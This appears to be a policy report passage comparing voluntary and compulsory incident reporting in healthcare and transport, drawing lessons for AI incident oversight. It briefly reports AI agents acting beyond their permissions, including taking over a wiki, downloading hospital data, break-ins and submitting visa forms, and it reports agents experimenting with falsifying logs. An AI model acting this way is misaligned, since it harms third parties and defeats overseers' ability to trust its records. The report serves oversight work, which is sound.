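*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a similar study by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), used a national sample of patients in Medicare, the American insurance programme mainly for older people. Reviewers examined the records of 780 patients discharged in October 2008 and found 302 harmful events. HHS OIG asked the hospitals whether staff had reported each one, and got answers about 293. Staff had reported 40 of them, or 14%, including only two of the 18 that led to death or permanent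 disability. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the hospitals were answering two years later and may have lost or withheld some reports.

Hospital managers gave two main explanations. For 62% of all the events, they thought staff had not believed there was anything to report, often because nobody had made an obvious mistake or the harm was a known side effect. Staff reported only one of 17 events involving catheters, a common cause of infection. For another 25%, managers said staff usually reported that kind of event but had not this time. AI developers can similarly get used to misbehaviour. OpenAI regarded its agents' takeover of the German wiki as another instance of a problem it had already documented.

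Kennerly, Kudyakov and da Graca (2014) found that voluntary reports and code searches would have revealed fewer than 5% of the harmful events at a large health system in Texas. The inspector general's newer report, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (HHS OIG, 2025), puts the share missed lower, at about half, for patients discharged in October 2018. But it also gave hospitals credit for events found by other kinds of surveillance. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that reviews of medical records had flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time monitoring of patients 40%. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from hospitals searching for harm rather than from staff reporting more of it.

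Voluntary reporting misses most adverse drug reactions. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared voluntary reports with more intensive monitoring. The median estimate was that 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. For specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

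A more recent review, *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, shows that reporting rates can vary widely even for severe reactions. Canada's national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. At one Australian hospital, staff had reported severe skin reactions to drugs in 71.6% of the 81 patients who had them. Although one figure is national and the other comes from a single hospital, the contrast suggests that local practice matters a great deal. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a 2009 review that had strongly linked under-reporting to what health workers know and believe about reporting.

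### What hospitals and nursing homes report when they must

In 2008, about half of American states required hospitals to report certain kinds of harm. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting Systems* (2012) checked whether those laws worked by tracing the same 293 events. State law required hospitals to report 35 of them, but hospitals had reported only three. Six of the 32 unreported events had contributed to a patient's death.

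For 31 of the 32 missing events, the hospitals had no record that staff had recognised the event, so they were mostly not hiding what they knew. Staff had often treated the patient's bleeding or infection without thinking of it as a result of medical care. A state could have raised its fines considerably without learning about these events, unless the fines had also made hospitals look harder for them.

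All three reports came from Pennsylvania, which required hospitals to report harm of any severity. The other states, most of which had narrower lists, received no reports of the 14 events that hospitals were required to report to them. A simple rule may be easier for staff to apply than a list of exceptions, but three reports are too few to establish that.

A fall that sends an elderly person to hospital with a serious injury is easier to recognize. Nursing homes must record such falls in their assessments of residents, which Medicare uses to publish a fall rate for each home. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) compared the assessments with hospitals' Medicare bills. Homes left out nearly 18,400 of 42,000 such falls between July 2022 and June 2023, according to Long Term Care Community Coalition's *Senior Care Policy Briefing* (2025). An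 earlier OIG study found that home health agencies had failed to report 55% of serious falls accurately, according to Long Term Care Community Coalition (2026).

The homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to have reported their falls. Families comparing homes may therefore have chosen one because it failed to report falls. A government that publicly ranked AI developers by number of reported incidents could likewise make those that underreport look safer.

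Hospital staff were much better at reporting falls to their own hospitals. The inspector general's January 2012 report says they had reported every fall in the sample, although the July report lists one in Indiana that they had not reported. The sample was small, and a nursing home reporting to Medicare is in a different position from a nurse reporting to a manager. A nurse's report did not lower a public rating, which may help explain the difference in reporting.

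### Comparing the two kinds of scheme directly

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) is the closest thing to a direct comparison. It covers 94 harm events that hospitals had captured, and so already knew about, in 2018. Hospitals reported externally five of the 15 events that they were required to report (33%) and seven of the 79 that they were not (9%), so they were almost four times as likely to report a known event when they had to.

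This is some of the best evidence in favour of compulsion, but it has limits. The events in the two groups were different, and 15 is a small number. The study also left out reports to patient safety organisations, which analyse hospitals' errors in confidence under a federal law that protects what they receive. Hospitals may have voluntarily reported many more events to them. But the investigators counted an event as unreported if the hospital did not know whether it had been reported, so the rate for compulsory reports may also be too low.

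Hospitals reported four of the nine infections they had to enter in a national system, where failing to report can reduce their Medicare payments, and one of the eight events they had to report to a state. Hospitals sometimes misread the rules. One did not report an infection because staff believed the patient had arrived with it, but the reviewers found that it had developed more than three days after admission.

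Evidence from cybersecurity is more about how reporting duties affect companies' behaviour than how many incidents they reveal. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes Kesari's 2023 study of US state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. Identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% where these laws applied, possibly because companies took more care. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report a breach even when the thief had also taken the key. After states closed that loophole, consumers' complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Companies that read a reporting duty this literally would probably do the same with the definition of a critical safety incident.

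Under the EU's aviation regulation, 376/2014, pilots, controllers, engineers and others must report certain types of occurrence and can report anything else voluntarily. Comparing the number of reports in each channel would not show which works better, because the two are meant to receive different events. A fair test would need one kind of event that some airlines had to report and others did not, plus a separate count of those events from a source such as flight recorders. Denmark's aviation law doesn't provide a fair test either, because it introduced a duty to report and immunity at the same time, so their effects can't be separated.

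Voluntary reporting schemes in American transport differ widely. One study estimated that the FAA's systems, which rely mainly on voluntary reports, received 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. At least ten other sources added to the main one, and air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports. A bird strike often leaves physical evidence, several people may notice it, and few of them have any reason to hide it. By contrast, only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined the confidential system for close calls that NASA runs for the railroad regulator.

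| Events | Kind of reporting | Share unreported |
|---|---|---|
| Harm at three hospitals, 2004 | Voluntary, by staff | 99% |
| Harm to Medicare patients, 2008 | Voluntary, by staff | 86% |
| Drug reactions, 12 countries | Mostly voluntary | 94% (median) |
| Collisions between aircraft and wildlife | Mainly voluntary | 9% |
| Harm that hospitals had to report to states, 2008 | Compelled | 91% |
| Harm that hospitals knew of and had to report, 2018 | Compelled | 67% |
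| Harm that hospitals knew of but did not have to report, 2018 | Voluntary | 91% |
| Serious falls in nursing homes, 2022–23 | Compelled | 43% |

Reporting rates vary widely within both voluntary and compelled schemes. How easily people can recognise an event and whether they lose anything by reporting it seem to matter at least as much as whether the law requires a report.

### Severity, detail and candour

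A scheme that receives fewer reports may still be more useful, depending on what they contain. Compulsory schemes usually cover serious harm, which leaves near-misses to voluntary ones. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents had harmed nobody and fewer than 1% had caused major harm. A duty to report only major harm would have excluded nearly all of those reports. But the unreported deaths in the hospital studies show that voluntary reporting is unreliable for the most serious cases.

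Voluntary reports can also explain more. Hospital managers told the inspector general that they knew their staff's reports were incomplete but relied on them because the people involved could describe the circumstances and identify which procedure had broken down. Hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 events that staff had reported in the 2012 study, and changed a policy after five. Some managers worried that the reports drew attention towards sudden, obvious events such as falls and away from slower ones such as blood clots. Voluntary AI reports may similarly draw attention towards break-ins and away from problems such as a model that gives slightly worse advice to thousands of people.

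A company that is legally required to answer may still not be candid. During investigations by NHTSA, the car safety regulator, manufacturers denied defects or sent confusing replies, and one later recalled its cars for the problem it had denied. Cruise submitted a compulsory report that didn't mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian. OpenAI's first voluntary statement about Hugging Face also left out the earlier warnings. The main difference is that the authorities could punish Cruise for the omission.

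### Estimating how many incidents remain unknown

For AI, the best comparison between press coverage and compelled reports concerns self-driving cars. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* found that the press-based AI Incident Database had no self-driving incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared, although companies had reported at least one collision to California in each of those months. A statistical test for dates when the pattern of incidents changed found five in the state's figures and three in the database's. Only two matched, so an official relying on the press would have missed three of the changes in the state's figures.

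Most kinds of AI incident have no compulsory record to compare with voluntary reports. Officials can still estimate how many incidents are missing from two incomplete lists by using capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. The biologists mark and release some fish, then see what share of a second catch has marks.

Suppose companies disclose 40 incidents, outsiders find 30, and 12 are on both lists. Outsiders have found 12 of the companies' 40, or 30%. If they have also found 30% of all incidents, their 30 finds must be 30% of the total, so the total is 100:

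40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two lists contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different incidents, which leaves 42 that nobody has reported.

This works only if outsiders are as likely to find an incident that a company has kept quiet as one it has disclosed. With AI that is doubtful, because journalists and researchers look into what companies announce. Suppose there really are 100 incidents and companies disclose 40. Outsiders find ten by their own efforts, and four of those happen to be among the 40. They then write about 20 more of the 40 because the companies have announced them. The outsiders' list now has 30 incidents, and 24 of them are also on the companies' list:

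40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

The lists contain 46 different incidents, so an official would conclude that only four were missing. In fact 54 are.

The official can correct this by leaving out the 20 incidents that outsiders learned of from the companies. The calculation is then 40 × 10 ÷ 4 = 100, which is right. But someone has to find out how outsiders learned of each incident, and a news article may not include that.

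Incidents that leave no trace outside the company cause a similar error. Suppose that, besides the 100 incidents in the original example, another 50 happened entirely inside companies' systems, and companies disclosed only five of those. Their list now has 45 incidents, while the outsiders' list and the overlap stay the same. The estimate is 45 × 30 ÷ 12, or about 113, but the true total is 150. Near-misses are especially likely to leave no outside trace and so be missed by the estimate.

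The estimate can also be too high. If officials fail to match four of the 12 shared incidents because the two lists describe them differently, the overlap falls to eight and the estimate rises to 150. This could easily happen with AI. OpenAI did not name the government whose hospital data its agent had downloaded, so someone who found traces of the download might list it as a new incident. A third list, perhaps from employees, would help statisticians check whether two of the lists overlap for reasons other than chance.

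*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* borrows other methods from epidemiology, but none estimates how many incidents are missing from every list. For now, capture–recapture would probably be most useful for finding a minimum number of incidents. If the estimate is far above the number of known incidents even though outsiders mostly follow companies' announcements, many incidents must be missing.

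### Checks that need no legal power

The inspector general could find the falls that nursing homes had not reported because Medicare already had the hospital bills. Governments also hold records that could reveal AI incidents, including the server logs of their own websites. Officials could search these logs for signs of AI agents, such as thousands of requests for one page or repeated attempts to get past a block. They could then ask each developer whether its agents had made the visits and whether it had already disclosed them. If developers confirmed 20 visits and had already disclosed five of them, officials could calculate the disclosure rate for at least one kind of event. This would not work for a false police tip or a visa form submitted by an agent, because it would look like an ordinary submission.

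Governments can also test models themselves where developers allow it. Britain's AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in ten of its 122 test runs, while Anthropic found three break-ins in 141,000 of its own test logs. These rates are not comparable because the institute counted a wider range of actions and ran different tests. But an official could ask Anthropic how often its logs contain the kinds of action the institute counted. A very low rate might mean that Anthropic's tests were safer, or that its reviewers had missed something.

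Reading logs at random would rarely settle that question. If outside reviewers had picked 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,000 logs at random, they would have had about a 2% chance of including any of the three with a break-in. The hospital method would be more efficient. Reviewers could search all the logs for triggers, such as a connection to an outside address, a password not supplied in the task or a change to a log file, then read the runs containing one. With the company's agreement, they could also plant harmless fake incidents to measure how many its monitors catch. If the monitors caught eight of 20 fakes and had found 12 real incidents, the true number of real incidents would be closer to 30, provided the fakes were about as hard to spot as the real ones.

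All of this depends on companies keeping their logs. *Beyond Predictable Paths* notes that the EU's AI Act requires logs for some systems to be kept for at least six months but does not specify which details of an agent's actions they must contain. It warns that six months may be too short for an attack that builds up slowly. The same may be true of other incidents, since Anthropic could have taken up to 24 weeks to discover its agent's first visa application. A government could ask developers to keep logs for two years and to include the agent's messages, its use of tools, changes to its memory and every connection it makes to an outside system. The connection records matter most to victims, who can match them against their own servers' records. Developers should also store a copy of the logs where agents cannot alter it, because METR found that OpenAI's agents had experimented with falsifying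 logs.

Companies may object that such logs contain trade secrets and users' private data. A government can partly address this by asking companies to keep the logs without handing them over. Officials would need access only after an incident, and could negotiate the terms then. If the logs were collected automatically, they would depend less on what staff think is worth saving. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, recommend exploring automatic collection, along with an independent agency to find the root causes of significant AI incidents.

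An outside investigation can go further than a log review, because investigators can ask staff what they knew and when. A government without compulsory powers would have to negotiate access, as METR did with OpenAI, and the company might rule out the most important questions. The government would probably get better terms if it negotiated them with developers before any incident, when nobody yet knows which questions will be embarrassing. It could also pay the investigators, so they would not need free services from the company they are investigating.

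Companies may have a reason to agree. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* says that companies cooperate with the NTSB's transport investigations partly because it has no regulatory power and they want to see what it learns. An investigator of AI failures could likewise share its technical findings early with developers that take part. But the NTSB can also subpoena evidence, which an investigator working by consent cannot do, so the agreement should let investigators publish the questions that the company declined to answer.
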